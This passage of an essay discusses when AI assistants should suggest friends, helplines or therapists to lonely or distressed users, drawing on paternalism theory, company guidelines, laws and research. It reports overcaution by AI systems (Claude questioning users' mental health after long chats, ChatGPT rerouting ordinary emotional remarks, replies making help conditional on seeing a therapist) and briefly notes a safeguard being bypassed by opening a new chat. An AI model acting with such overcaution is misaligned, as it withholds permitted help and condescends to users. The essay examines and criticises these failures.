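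Covert steering is harder to notice. An assistant might detect emotional conversations after midnight and gradually make its replies duller so that people lose interest and go to sleep. This might work, but it would be paternalistic in the same way as Malcolm buying up the cigarettes. The design would be much easier to defend if the assistant said that it keeps late-night replies short and that Dana could change this.

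Exaggeration is also covert steering. Cholbi ranks paternalistic lies by how deeply they interfere with a person's thinking, using the example of a mother who doesn't want her adult son to drink. The worst lie keeps him from ever seeing alcohol as an option. It is less bad to exaggerate the dangers so that he decides against drinking, and least bad to hide a friend's call inviting him to a bar after he has already decided to abstain. Telling Dana that people who lose touch for three weeks rarely get their friends back would be the middle kind of lie. It would distort her decision, while an honest offer to help with a text she already wants to send would not.

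An assistant can also make people uncomfortable by being open about its reasoning. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers users' underlying motives from their interactions, warns that users may dislike how much it can work out about them, especially when its conclusions seem critical. If an assistant told Dana that she was avoiding her friends out of shame, it might well offend her. It is safer to ask about what she has said. The same paper suggests letting users edit what the system proposes, and Dana could similarly correct a tentative guess about why she has gone quiet.

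Finally, an assistant can treat distress as incompetence. "You're too upset to think about this clearly" may be true of someone in a panic, but people often make sound decisions while crying. The remark is also hard to answer, because getting angry about it looks like proof. *Who's in Charge?* has sample replies that instead ask what matters most to the user or what they think the right path is. These can be evasive if someone has asked for an opinion, but they leave the decision to the upset person.

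### Why silence isn't neutral

Omissions can be paternalistic too, so a designer may not avoid the problem by building an assistant that never brings up other people. Cholbi's simplest example of paternalism is withholding information from someone for their own benefit. Galley describes David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, who meets a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He has the evidence ready but says nothing because he has decided that she is incapable of weighing it. Galley argues that this silence is paternalistic. Galley's argument concerns persuasion about moral and political questions, so it covers only part of Dana's case. It would apply if a designer removed all mention of counselling because distressed users "can't handle it", but not if an assistant stayed quiet out of tact.

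Someone who stays silent out of tact can still fail a person. If a friend listened to Dana every night for three weeks and never asked whether anybody else knew, she might later wonder why. The friend can respect her choices without pretending not to have noticed.

Companies can also benefit when their assistants don't encourage human contact. If an assistant keeps Dana talking every night by never mentioning friends, the company gains a regular user and can describe the omission as respect for her autonomy. The incentive is mixed, since a customer on a flat monthly fee costs the company more the more she types, but the company still wants her to renew. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes treating conversational assistants as fiduciaries, a legal term for people such as trustees who must put someone else's interests before their own. Companies could then try to keep users engaged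 only when it served the users' interests. The paper discusses the worry that a fiduciary assistant would refuse to recommend a vape on health grounds, and replies that a fiduciary is an adviser who respects the user's autonomy and isn't meant to be a moral authority.

Self-interest can also lead to too many suggestions. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to make its assistant recommend a therapist at the first sign of sadness. This would not be paternalism by Dworkin's definition, because the company would not be acting solely for the user's good, but it would be no better for the user. Fox's partial excuse for people who act out of care would not apply.

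Both possibilities make motives a poor basis for a practical test. Shiffrin and Tsai define the wrong of paternalism partly by what the paternalist thinks of the other person. But nobody can say with confidence what an assistant thinks of Dana, and its makers may have several motives at once. Designers can instead ask what a reply would assume about her if a person had written it. This test is compatible with Cholbi's view that people can be paternalistic without intending or realizing it.

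### Minors and impaired judgement

Mill meant his principle for adults. His statement of it, which opens Dworkin's early essay *Paternalism* (not the encyclopedia entry of the same title), covers only people "of ripe years". For children, Mill reversed the burden of proof, so anyone who objects to interference for a child's good has to explain why. Shiffrin goes further and doesn't count treating children as children as paternalism at all. In another of Groll's cases, a father forbids his ten-year-old to go to a deafening concert, and hardly anyone would say he wrongs her.

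But Groll stipulates that the father is entitled to decide, and an assistant is not a parent. So the argument gives an assistant more reason to involve an adult who has that authority, but doesn't entitle it to take on the role itself. If Dana were fourteen, an assistant could suggest talking to a parent, relative or school counsellor without waiting for an opening from her, and could suggest it again on another night. It still shouldn't lie to her or withhold help with her homework. It also shouldn't assume that a parent is the right adult, since a parent may be the person she is afraid of.

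Age is also a crude measure, because a seventeen-year-old may judge her own situation as well as many adults do, and an assistant often has to guess someone's age. If it mistakes an adult for a child, it commits the insult that Shiffrin describes, while the opposite mistake may lead it to drop a subject that somebody ought to pursue. When the signs are mixed, the best first step is one that would be acceptable with an adult or a child, such as asking openly who else knows.

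Impaired judgement is harder to define. Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, lists what can make a choice less than voluntary on Feinberg's account: coercion, ignorance of relevant facts, a disturbed emotional state, mistaken reasoning and a lack of careful thought. Feinberg treated voluntariness as a matter of degree because few decisions are free of all five. A strict standard would rule out someone who is sleeping badly after a breakup, along with most people on most days. Begon observes that we are all incompetent in this sense some of the time and would not want others to interfere whenever it happened. She also warns that whoever sets the threshold may build in an existing mistrust of certain groups. People with a psychiatric diagnosis seem especially exposed to this, since others can easily attribute an ordinary preference to the illness.

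Even when someone's judgement is impaired, soft paternalism permits stepping in to inform them or to find out whether they are choosing voluntarily, and if they are, it requires respecting their choice. Suppose Dana has been drinking and wants to send her former partner a furious message at one in the morning. The assistant could say that the message may read differently tomorrow and offer to keep it as a draft. If she understands that and still wants to send it tonight, the assistant should help. But signs of psychosis or danger to life are different because they make the conversation acute. In such cases, even helplines that normally wait for consent may have policies for acting without it.

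### A test for a suggestion

These arguments can be boiled down to four questions for a designer to ask about any suggestion to an adult in a non-acute conversation:

- Is it open? The user can see what the assistant is suggesting and why, and would not feel tricked on learning how the suggestion came about.
- Is it relevant? It responds to something the user has said, and not just to a category such as "sad" or "up late".
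- Is it new to the person? It adds a fact, an option or a way of doing something that the user hasn't already mentioned or turned down.
- Can the user refuse it at no cost? The help, the warmth and the conversation continue either way.

Some of these questions matter more than others. A suggestion that the user can't refuse without losing help is paternalistic on almost any of these accounts, whereas one that isn't new is only irritating, though more so each time. For a minor, the third question matters much less and relevance somewhat less, but openness matters just as much. Bad advice can also pass the test. A suggestion to ring a violent former partner, for example, could be open, relevant, new and easy to refuse.

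Suppose Dana asks the assistant one night to make her message about the sofa sound less bitter. She adds that she knows she should answer her friends but can't face explaining the last three weeks. The assistant could reply, "It sounds like you're in a lot of pain. A support network is really important. Try contacting a friend or a therapist, and then we can work on your message." Nothing in this reply is hidden, and friends are relevant, but Dana has just said she knows she should answer them. The suggestion of a therapist might be new to her, although nothing she wrote prompted it. The last clause is the worst part, because it makes help with her message depend on her doing as the assistant says.

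A better reply would first rewrite the message, then add, "You said explaining the three weeks is the part you can't face. You might not have to. 'Sorry I went quiet, it's been a rough month' would do for now. Or we can leave that and stick to the sofa." The ready-made sentence is still a nudge because it makes answering easier, but Dana can see how it works, and it addresses the obstacle she described. She may not have considered replying without explaining herself, and if she ignores the idea, she still has the rewritten message she came for. The same reply would be worse the following night because she would have already heard the suggestion.

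## Deciding when to suggest other people

A suggestion can pass all four questions and still be pointless. If Dana has just written that she spent Sunday with her sister and feels a bit better, an assistant has little reason to bring up her friends that night, even tactfully. Designers also have to decide what evidence justifies mentioning other people, and how much more an assistant needs before it does more than ask about them.

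### Signs that carry some weight

A sign is informative if it is much more common among people who have reason to turn to someone than among everyone else. Crying after a breakup is weak evidence because nearly everybody does it. Distress that has gone on for weeks is more informative, and clinicians generally diagnose major depression only after at least two weeks of symptoms. It also matters whether the distress is easing. Someone who still writes every night but sounds less miserable each time is probably recovering.

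Assistants are bad at noticing that a problem has lasted when each conversation starts afresh. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that testers who had shared signs of suicidal thoughts in one chat with Claude could still get detailed information about harmful substances by opening another. An assistant that misses something that serious will also miss three weeks of bad nights, but it can ask how long things have been like this.

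The most relevant factor in this decision is whether the user has withdrawn from other people, compared with their own habits. Someone who has always seen two friends a month is not withdrawing if they see two this month. Dana is withdrawing, because she used to answer her friends and has stopped.

Loss of function is a stronger sign of a serious problem than bad sleep, which by itself is very common after a breakup. Someone who is missing work, not eating or forgetting to collect a child from school probably needs more help than a good listener can give. Function is also easier to ask about than mood, because questions such as whether the user went to work have a yes-or-no answer.

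A user who says "You're the only one I've told" may have kept one matter private, such as a debt or a miscarriage, while having plenty of people to talk to about everything else. The Elon survey found that this is common. The user may instead have nobody to talk to about anything, which is much more worrying. The sentence alone doesn't show which is true. Dana is somewhere in between, because she has friends but has told none of them the full story.

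Finally, the user may need something that an assistant can't provide, such as an examination of a lump, a prescription or company in a hospital waiting room. Common Sense Media adds that good advice on personal struggles requires context that a friend, doctor or counsellor may already have. Dana's assistant has heard only her side of the breakup, while a friend who had dinner with the couple every month knows things that she might never think to type. An assistant can recognize this sign without guessing at anyone's state of mind, so it can act on it even when the user is in a good mood.

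### Signs that carry very little

One sad message, a late hour, a dark joke or a passing mention of an old diagnosis is weak evidence that an assistant should suggest other people. People who work nights talk to assistants at three in the morning, and many people with a diagnosis are managing it well.

Heavy use can be a reason to look for other signs, but it isn't enough on its own to justify suggesting other people. Fang and colleagues found that longer use was associated with loneliness. *Who's in Charge?* found frequent consultation in almost all conversations that showed at least moderate reliance on AI, but this doesn't mean that most heavy users are reliant. A programmer may use an assistant for nine hours a day and then go out with friends.

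An assistant should also notice evidence against making a suggestion. A user who mentions a therapist, a weekend with relatives or a long phone call with a friend has already done what the assistant might have proposed.

### A scale that takes account of other support

*Who's in Charge?* also offers a way to grade these signs. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. A smaller model screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on several four-level scales, three of which matter here.

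| | None | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Stable, with adequate support | Some stress, but coping well and support intact | Acute distress, a major upheaval or impaired decision-making | Acute crisis or imminent danger |
| Reliance | AI is one resource among many | Habitual checking or unease without AI, but normal daily life | Difficulty functioning without AI, with many problems taken to it | Unable to function without AI, and other support has collapsed |
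| Attachment | Practical, with no emotional bond | A pleasant routine, with self-worth unaffected | A strong bond that substitutes for relationships | Sense of self bound up with the AI |

The scale depends largely on whether the user still has other sources of support. Stress counts as mild vulnerability while support is intact, attachment counts as moderate when the AI starts to replace relationships, and reliance counts as severe when other support has collapsed. Two people could therefore write equally miserable messages and get different ratings because one of them still has support, such as a brother she is having dinner with tomorrow.

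Most users rated high for reliance or vulnerability still had some human support. In conversations with moderate or severe reliance, most users had partial support, meaning some human help with gaps that the AI filled. Roughly a quarter had support that was absent, estranged or rejected. Among vulnerable users, partial support was also the most common, and strong support was more common than collapsed support. The gaps included relatives who, like Dana's friends, didn't know how bad things were. So when an assistant asks a struggling user who else knows, there is usually someone to talk about.

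The scale is of limited use for deciding when an assistant should suggest other people. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". A one-level error can also change whether the assistant makes a suggestion at all. These limits matter less for describing broad patterns, which was the researchers' purpose.

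They also rated each conversation separately. One of Dana's evening conversations might count as mild vulnerability, since she is stressed but coherent and busy with a sofa. Three weeks of these conversations look more like moderate vulnerability, because she has been through a major upheaval and drifted away from the people who would normally help her.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

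In guidance published in October 2025, OpenAI distinguishes healthy use of ChatGPT from emotional reliance, in which a user shows potential signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It trained ChatGPT to encourage real-world connection when users show these signs. OpenAI estimates that this training reduced the rate of replies that fall short of its guidelines by about 80% in real traffic. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, an automated grader scored the updated model 97% compliant and the previous version 50%.

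OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the test was built around cases the company's models were handling badly, so the 50% does not mean that half of ordinary replies were poor. Clinicians found a smaller improvement, with 42% fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o gave. Across all of OpenAI's mental health topics, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

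The bigger problem for designers is that every conversation in this test indicated emotional reliance. A model could therefore do well on it by telling all its users to see their friends, even though that advice would be a mistake in some ordinary conversations.

OpenAI's published example shows how easily a model can overdo encouraging human contact. A user remarks that they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model replies that it is meant to add to what people give the user, not replace them, explains what real people can offer, and then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The question is good and would have been enough. An adult already knows that real people can surprise them, and a single remark is weak evidence that they need to be told.

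Dana's situation became worrying only over several weeks, and OpenAI has since worked on risk that builds up this way. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Without the starting rates, these percentages don't show how often the model still fails. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between replies with and without the summaries, which is some evidence that they don't make ChatGPT overreact.

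The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so Dana's three weeks of loneliness would not produce one. Extending them to loneliness would mean keeping notes on ordinary sadness, which many users would dislike. The summaries also contain mistakes. Graders gave them 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and a false note that Dana has no friends could distort weeks of replies. Shi and colleagues want regulators to limit memory between emotionally supportive conversations because they think it deepens attachment, but that limit would make lasting loneliness harder to detect. The assistant can avoid most of this conflict by asking Dana how long she has felt this way, which doesn't require any system to keep a record.

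OpenAI's broader rules are in its Model Spec, which publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In 2025 OpenAI added an explicit goal that models should support and respect users' real-world relationships. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version, which is organized around five values. The two relevant to Dana are human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and says care includes attending to their circumstances. A new subsection of the Model Spec covers how conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what someone wants.

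These values favour using what Dana has said on other nights and leaving the decision to her, but they don't settle when to speak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Dana's case is difficult because saying nothing and asking about her friends are both defensible.

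Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave, relies even more on judgement. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Dana might well endorse getting help with the furniture message, but perhaps not going three weeks without telling anyone else.

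Anthropic also lets users switch off suggestions of professional help, for example by saying they just want to vent without being redirected to therapy, as long as risk indicators are absent. This is a sensible rule for non-acute conversations because it treats the suggestion as a default that an adult can decline in advance. However, the passage does not define a risk indicator, and it mentions only professional help, so Claude has to judge whether a user who doesn't want to hear about therapy would also object to a question about friends. If Dana said she only wanted to vent, the safest reading would be that she wants to be heard first, and the assistant could avoid asking about her friends that evening unless she brought them up.

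Companies that build products on Claude can restrict it further. Anthropic lists "Don't discuss emotionally difficult topics" as an instruction that Claude should generally follow. Claude must still refer people to emergency services when a life is at risk, and it must be willing to say what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. A shop's customer service bot might therefore tell someone in Dana's position only that it can't discuss her breakup, without suggesting anyone she could talk to.

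Anthropic explains its preference for judgement with a rule it decided against, which the technology news site The Decoder reports as "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". Anthropic worries that a model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the person may learn to put covering itself ahead of meeting people's needs. But outsiders can't easily check a model's judgement. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, criticizes how briefly Anthropic describes its more specific guidelines, including those on where to draw lines on psychological advice, which would matter most to Dana.

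Anthropic and OpenAI have both focused more of their published work on emergencies. Anthropic's account of how it protects users' wellbeing concentrates on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most evaluations in the field have focused on emergencies, leaving a gap in knowledge about the full range of mental health conversations.

### What the law requires

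Lawmakers have also started with emergencies. California's Senate Bill 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, applies to companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. They must also publish and follow a protocol on suicide and self-harm that includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, also requires crisis referrals and regular reminders that the user is not talking to a person.

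Neither law requires an assistant to do anything about an adult who is lonely, sleeping badly and out of touch with friends, so designers decide whether it should. The laws also may not cover every general assistant. Shi and colleagues call California's definition of a companion chatbot reasonably broad, but they want legislators to make clear that it includes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

They also want the law to cover more than single conversations. Assistants would have to tell users when a conversation has shifted from a task to emotional support, and periodically encourage them to share their concerns with a friend, relative or professional. The aim is reasonable, because a single conversation can't reveal a gradual change in someone's habits. But a scheduled prompt would appear even if the user had just come home from dinner with friends. Requiring such prompts by law would produce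 many false alarms, which are already the main difficulty in spotting non-acute trouble.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1%, or 10,000, warrant concern. Its designers build a detector that catches 80% of those (its sensitivity) and ignores 95% of the others (its specificity).

The detector flags 8,000 of the 10,000 conversations that warrant concern and misses 2,000. It also flags 5% of the remaining 990,000, which is 49,500. Of its 57,500 alarms, only 8,000 are right:

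8,000 ÷ (8,000 + 49,500) ≈ 14%

About six of every seven flagged users wouldn't need a suggestion. Catching every real case would increase the share of correct flags to only 17%, while raising specificity from 95% to 99% would bring it to 45%. OpenAI describes the same trade-off in a footnote to its October 2025 figures, comparing it to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

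Requiring a second sign also reduces false alarms. If the second sign were as accurate as the first and independent of it, 6,400 of the real cases and 2,475 of the others would show both. Then 72% of alarms would be right, though the assistant would miss 3,600 real cases instead of 2,000. But signs are rarely independent. Someone revising for a law exam may sleep badly, ignore their friends and use an assistant every night for a month, all because of the exam. A designer who counted these as three independent signs would be far too confident.

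A weak sign therefore justifies a question but not a referral. Sending 57,500 people to a therapist would be a mistake for 49,500 of them. Asking the same people how long they have felt this way, or whether anyone else knows, takes each person a few seconds. The answer is also a second sign, often a better one than anything a detector could infer, because people can explain what is happening. The law student, for example, can mention the exam.

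For ambiguous requests, Anthropic recommends a related exercise: imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose the best reply for all of them. Anthropic developed it mainly for requests involving dangerous information, but it works here too. Of 1,000 users who set off the invented detector, about 140 would warrant concern. "You should talk to a professional about this" would annoy many of the other 860, while "has it been like this for long?" would suit almost everyone.

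Unnecessary referrals are harder to justify if referrals do little even for people who need them. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting a professional. If referrals reliably led people to get help, there would be a strong argument for accepting perhaps six false alarms for every real one, because an unnecessary referral causes a moment of irritation, whereas a missed depression can take months of someone's life. But false alarms may also do lasting damage, since someone who has brushed off the same advice on ten ordinary nights may not notice it on the night it applies.

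### When assistants raised the alarm too often

The best-known complaints concern Claude. In 2025, Anthropic began inserting a reminder into long conversations. Users did not see it, but they sometimes got Claude to reveal it. Among other things, the reminder instructed Claude to watch for signs of mania, psychosis or detachment from reality and to share its concerns openly, and allowed it to suggest talking to a professional or someone the user trusted. People who had spent hours on a novel, a theory or code complained online that Claude had suddenly turned cold and started to question their mental health.

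These complaints are anecdotes, so they don't show how often the reminder misfired, and people it helped had less reason to post about it. Still, conversation length was a poor trigger. It makes sense to remind a model of its instructions during a long conversation, because models can become less reliable as a chat goes on, and OpenAI tests long conversations separately for this reason. But a long conversation is only a sign of heavy use, which is weak evidence that anything is wrong with the user.

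OpenAI had a similar problem that year when it began switching sensitive conversations to models it considered safer. Users complained that ordinary emotional remarks set off the switch. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the restrictions it had adopted because of mental health concerns had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no mental health problems.

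In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude to add needless warnings, moralize unasked, condescend to users about their ability to make their own decisions, or answer psychological questions poorly out of excessive caution. Anthropic also concedes that Claude may not always behave as the document describes. Telling a model not to be preachy isn't enough to stop it from suggesting human contact too readily, particularly if it is also told to look for symptoms whenever a chat runs long.

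### From saying nothing to a firm recommendation

An assistant should first check for signs of danger, because a crisis needs the crisis rule and not a carefully graded response. If there are none, it can choose from five steps:

1. **Say nothing about other people.** The assistant helps with whatever the user asked. This is right for a single sad message, and for any amount of use without other signs.
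2. **Ask about the problem.** "How long has it been this bad?" is useful when there may be a sign but the assistant can't tell.
3. **Ask about other people.** "Does anyone else know about this?" needs one sign that has held up, such as several weeks of distress or a clear withdrawal from friends.
4. **Make a tentative suggestion.** This needs several signs, or an answer which shows that the user has people to turn to but has lost touch with them. It should build on something the user has said.
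5. **Recommend contact firmly and give the reason.** This is for a need that the assistant can't meet, or for a loss of function that is continuing.

The assistant should take the lowest step that is likely to be enough, and it can skip earlier questions that the user has already answered. If a user describes a new lump, the assistant doesn't need to ask about their social life before recommending that they see a doctor. The thresholds for suggesting other people can be lower for teenagers. One of OpenAI's four commitments for users under 18 is to encourage offline relationships and trusted resources.

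New information is the only good reason to make a firmer suggestion. If Dana ignores a question about her friends, her silence doesn't show that she is doing worse than she seemed, and an assistant that responds by pressing harder is nagging. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, based on the arithmetic and on what each sign can plausibly show, and a designer would have to test them on real users.

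On the first night, when Dana wanted help with a message about furniture, the right step was to say nothing about other people. When she mentioned later that she was hardly sleeping, the assistant could have asked how long that had been going on. By the night she said she had stopped answering her friends, it had enough reason to ask whether any of them knew what had happened.

After three weeks she has reached the fourth step. Her distress has persisted, she has withdrawn from people she used to talk to, and she has said that she knows she should answer them but can't face explaining. The breakup may well have caused all three signs, so they are weaker evidence than three independent signs would be. But her own explanation is better evidence than the other two, because it shows that she wants to be back in touch and what is stopping her. It is therefore reasonable for the assistant to suggest,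 tentatively, how she might answer a friend, but not to firmly recommend that she see a therapist.

If she stopped going to work, or was sleeping even less after another month, the assistant could say plainly that she should see a doctor, and why. If she mentions instead that a friend came round on Saturday and stayed until midnight, it can drop the subject and go back to discussing the sofa.

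## Choosing which person or service to suggest

Dana's assistant has reason to make a tentative suggestion, but "talk to someone" would leave her to work out whom, which is the hardest part. A friend can help with practical things, such as bringing her dinner or carrying a sofa, but can't treat depression or prescribe medication as a doctor can. The assistant has to work out what the user needs and who could provide it soon enough to be useful. The table compares the main options and gives rough times, which vary widely between countries.

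| Option | What it offers | What it costs the user | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend or relative | Company, practical help, knowledge of the user's life | Privacy, pride, the awkwardness of asking | Often the same day |
| Peer supporter or group | Someone who has been through something similar | Usually no money, but personal disclosure to strangers | Minutes online, days or weeks for a group |
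| Non-crisis support line | A listener, with no further commitment | Usually no money, but explaining everything from the start | Minutes, during opening hours |
| Family doctor or therapist | Diagnosis and treatment | Often fees and time off work | Days for some doctors, months for some therapists |
| Debt, housing or abuse service | Expert help with the cause of the distress | Often no money, but paperwork and disclosure | The same day by phone, longer for an appointment |

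### Friends and relatives

Friends and relatives are usually the first people to consider when someone is lonely or has withdrawn. They already know the user, and they will still be around next week. The main difficulty is having to ask, which many people avoid for fear of being a burden. Several sets of experiments suggest that people exaggerate how unwelcome they would be.

*The Surprise of Reaching Out* (Liu, Rim and colleagues, 2022) found that people underestimate how much others appreciate hearing from them. In one experiment, college students wrote a short message to a friend on campus they hadn't spoken to in a while and predicted how much the friend would appreciate it. When the researchers delivered the messages, the friends appreciated them more than the writers had predicted. The researchers think this is partly because senders don't take into account the pleasure of getting an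 unexpected message.

People do seem to underestimate how much others appreciate hearing from them, but only slightly. Clearer Thinking's *Replication of a study from "The Surprise of Reaching Out"* repeated another of the experiments with 742 people, who each named an acquaintance. Half imagined contacting that person, and half imagined that person contacting them. On a seven-point scale, those who imagined being contacted rated their own appreciation at 4.77, while those who imagined making contact guessed 4.46 for the other person's. The difference was 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.32 in the original. Clearer Thinking notes that people may have named acquaintances they especially wanted to hear from. The campus experiment avoids this problem because the friends rated messages they had received.

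Someone may enjoy getting a message without being glad to help. In *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, Zhao and Epley tested requests for help in six experiments with 2,118 people. Those who needed help underestimated how willing others would be to give it, and overestimated, by 0.28 to 1.53 standard deviations, how inconvenienced the helpers would feel. These findings are more relevant to the fear of being a burden, but most of the favours were small, such as lending a phone or taking a photo, whereas listening to a friend talk about a breakup can take a whole evening, and the friend may need to talk again a few days later.

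The experiments closest to disclosing distress are about revealing secrets. *Let It Go* (Kardas, Kumar and Epley) reports 12 experiments on revealing negative information. Two of them asked people to tell someone they knew a real secret they had been keeping from that person. People expected harsher judgement than they got. Dana would also be telling her friends something she has hidden, so this is some reason to think they would be kinder than she fears. But it doesn't address the worry about being a burden, since a friend could think no less of her and still be worn out by repeated long phone calls.

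Liu said in PsyPost's *Study identifies a robust tendency to underestimate how much others appreciate* (2022) that the experiments did not examine people who had fallen out, and that the results might differ for them. Dana hasn't fallen out with anyone, but she has ignored her friends' messages for three weeks, and one of them may be hurt.

Some people do react badly to distress. Reavley, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *A nationally representative survey of the impact of discrimination*, questioned 2,613 Australian adults who had a mental health problem or high distress. In the past year, 41.0% had been treated unfairly in making or keeping friends because of their mental health, and 41.4% had been treated unfairly by their family for the same reason. Among those who reported unfair treatment by friends, 42.3% said friends had avoided them or cut contact. The survey covered a year of living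 with a mental health problem, not the response to a single conversation, so it doesn't contradict the experiments, but it does show that many reactions can be bad even when the average is good.

Interviews with young people who have depression were similarly mixed. In *Stigma and its impact on disclosure and mental health secrecy*, some described other people's discomfort as humiliating and came to see disclosure as more harmful than helpful. In *Strategies to overcome mental health stigma*, nearly all said talking had been very helpful despite stigmatizing responses.

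An assistant can therefore tell Dana that a message would probably be more welcome than she expects, but it can't promise that the friend will handle the rest of the conversation well. It makes sense to ask which friend has helped with this sort of thing before, since the closest friend isn't always the best listener. A friend or relative is the wrong choice if they are part of the problem or have already responded to the user's distress with contempt. They are also not enough when the user needs medical treatment.

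### Peer supporters and groups

Peer support comes from someone who has been through a similar difficulty. It can suit people who feel that their friends don't understand, or who don't want to burden them. Hackmann, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health peer support relationship*, identify five features that help these relationships work: acceptance, personalization, empowerment, availability and reciprocity. Reciprocity fits Li's explanation of why students became less lonely by texting another student but not by texting a chatbot.

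The broadest evidence comes from *The effectiveness, implementation, and experiences of peer support approaches for mental health* (Cooper, Saunders and colleagues, 2024), which combined 35 earlier reviews covering 426 studies of paid peer workers. Most of the reviews that pooled trials found a small improvement in recovery, with estimates ranging from 0.14 to 0.29 standard deviations. Recovery here means roughly a person's sense of leading a worthwhile life, whether or not they still have symptoms. The estimates for hope were similar, at 0.14 to 0.31.

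Effects on symptoms were weaker. In the three reviews that measured depression at the end of treatment in broad groups of patients, it improved by between 0.05 and 0.10 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect. Two reviews found larger improvements, of 0.37 and 0.39, for depression during pregnancy or in the year after a birth. This may be because new parents value someone who has recently been through the same thing, but the reviews don't show that.

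Even the findings on recovery and hope are weak, because Cooper and colleagues rated 97% of the reviews as low or critically low in quality. The one high-quality review, which covered schizophrenia and similar illnesses, found no clear effect on either outcome. But UPSIDES, an international randomized trial for people with severe mental illness, found gains in hope, empowerment and social inclusion, according to *Experiences of service users receiving peer support in mental health services*.

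A newer review of online programmes found more encouraging results for symptoms. *Digital peer support interventions for people with mental health conditions* (Croke, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) covers 29 studies with 5,825 participants. Depression improved by 0.28 standard deviations, anxiety by 0.47 and personal recovery by 0.23. The results for depression and anxiety hardly changed when the researchers left out the studies most at risk of bias.

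The difference from the older reviews may be due to who took part. Of the 29 studies, 17 focused on common conditions such as depression and anxiety, whereas many of the reviews in the 2024 paper covered severe mental illness. About a third of the newer studies also compared peer support with a waiting list, which makes a benefit easier to show than a comparison with ordinary care. Only five reported on safety, so the review provides little evidence about how often online peer support causes harm.

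None of this research tested an assistant sending someone to an online forum after a breakup. The participants had mental health conditions, and many of the peers had training. The best reason to suggest a breakup group to Dana is that its members would understand why she can't sleep, and she wouldn't have to apologize to them for three weeks of silence. A group is a poor choice if its members mostly brood together, if the user needs treatment soon, or if she lives somewhere so small that she would know many of the members.

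### Support lines and friendly calls

A warmline is a phone line for people who need support but are not in crisis. According to *Why Warmlines Matter*, calls are free, and the people who answer have experienced mental health problems themselves and are not clinicians. A warmline suits someone who wants to talk to a person tonight without starting treatment or telling anyone they know.

Opening hours are a common problem. Illinois runs a line from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., Monday to Saturday, according to NAMI Chicago, a mental health charity. Wildflower Alliance's *Peer Support Line* opens at 7 p.m. Eastern time and closes at 9 p.m. or 10 p.m., with one person answering at a time, so callers may have to keep trying. Neither would help Dana at two in the morning. American Psychiatric Association's *Warm Lines* quotes a study that concluded that overnight lines can help with loneliness when other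 services are closed. The 988 line is open all night, and GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, describes it as serving people in emotional distress as well as those in suicidal crisis. It is a reasonable fallback for someone who badly needs to talk and has nobody awake to call.

The evidence on warmlines is thin. *Why Warmlines Matter* cites a study that followed 92 callers from 2011 to 2013 and found that they used crisis services less over time. But people often start calling when things are at their worst, so some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway.

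A randomized trial provides better evidence that friendly phone calls can help. *Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls on Loneliness* (Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues, 2021) reports on 240 clients of a Texas meal-delivery charity, whose average age was about 69. Half received regular calls for four weeks in the summer of 2020, during the pandemic, and half received none. The 16 callers were aged 17 to 23, and their conversation training was a one-hour video session on listening and asking about whatever the other person brought up. They called every weekday in the first week. After that, participants could choose two to five calls a week, and 58% stayed with five.

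Loneliness fell from 6.5 to 5.2 on a scale from 3 to 9 among people who received calls, and from 6.5 to 6.3 among those who didn't. The difference at the end was 0.48 standard deviations. Depression and anxiety also improved, by 0.31 and 0.35 standard deviations. The share of people with at least mild anxiety fell from 50% to 36% in the group that received calls and hardly changed in the other group. However, a second loneliness scale showed no statistically significant effect, and participants' networks of friends and family did not grow.

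These results are impressive for such brief training, but they don't show that giving someone a phone number works. The students made the calls, and each participant had a regular caller, whereas someone who rings a warmline has to place the call and may reach a different person each time. The trial is more relevant to suggesting a relative who could ring Dana for ten minutes every evening.

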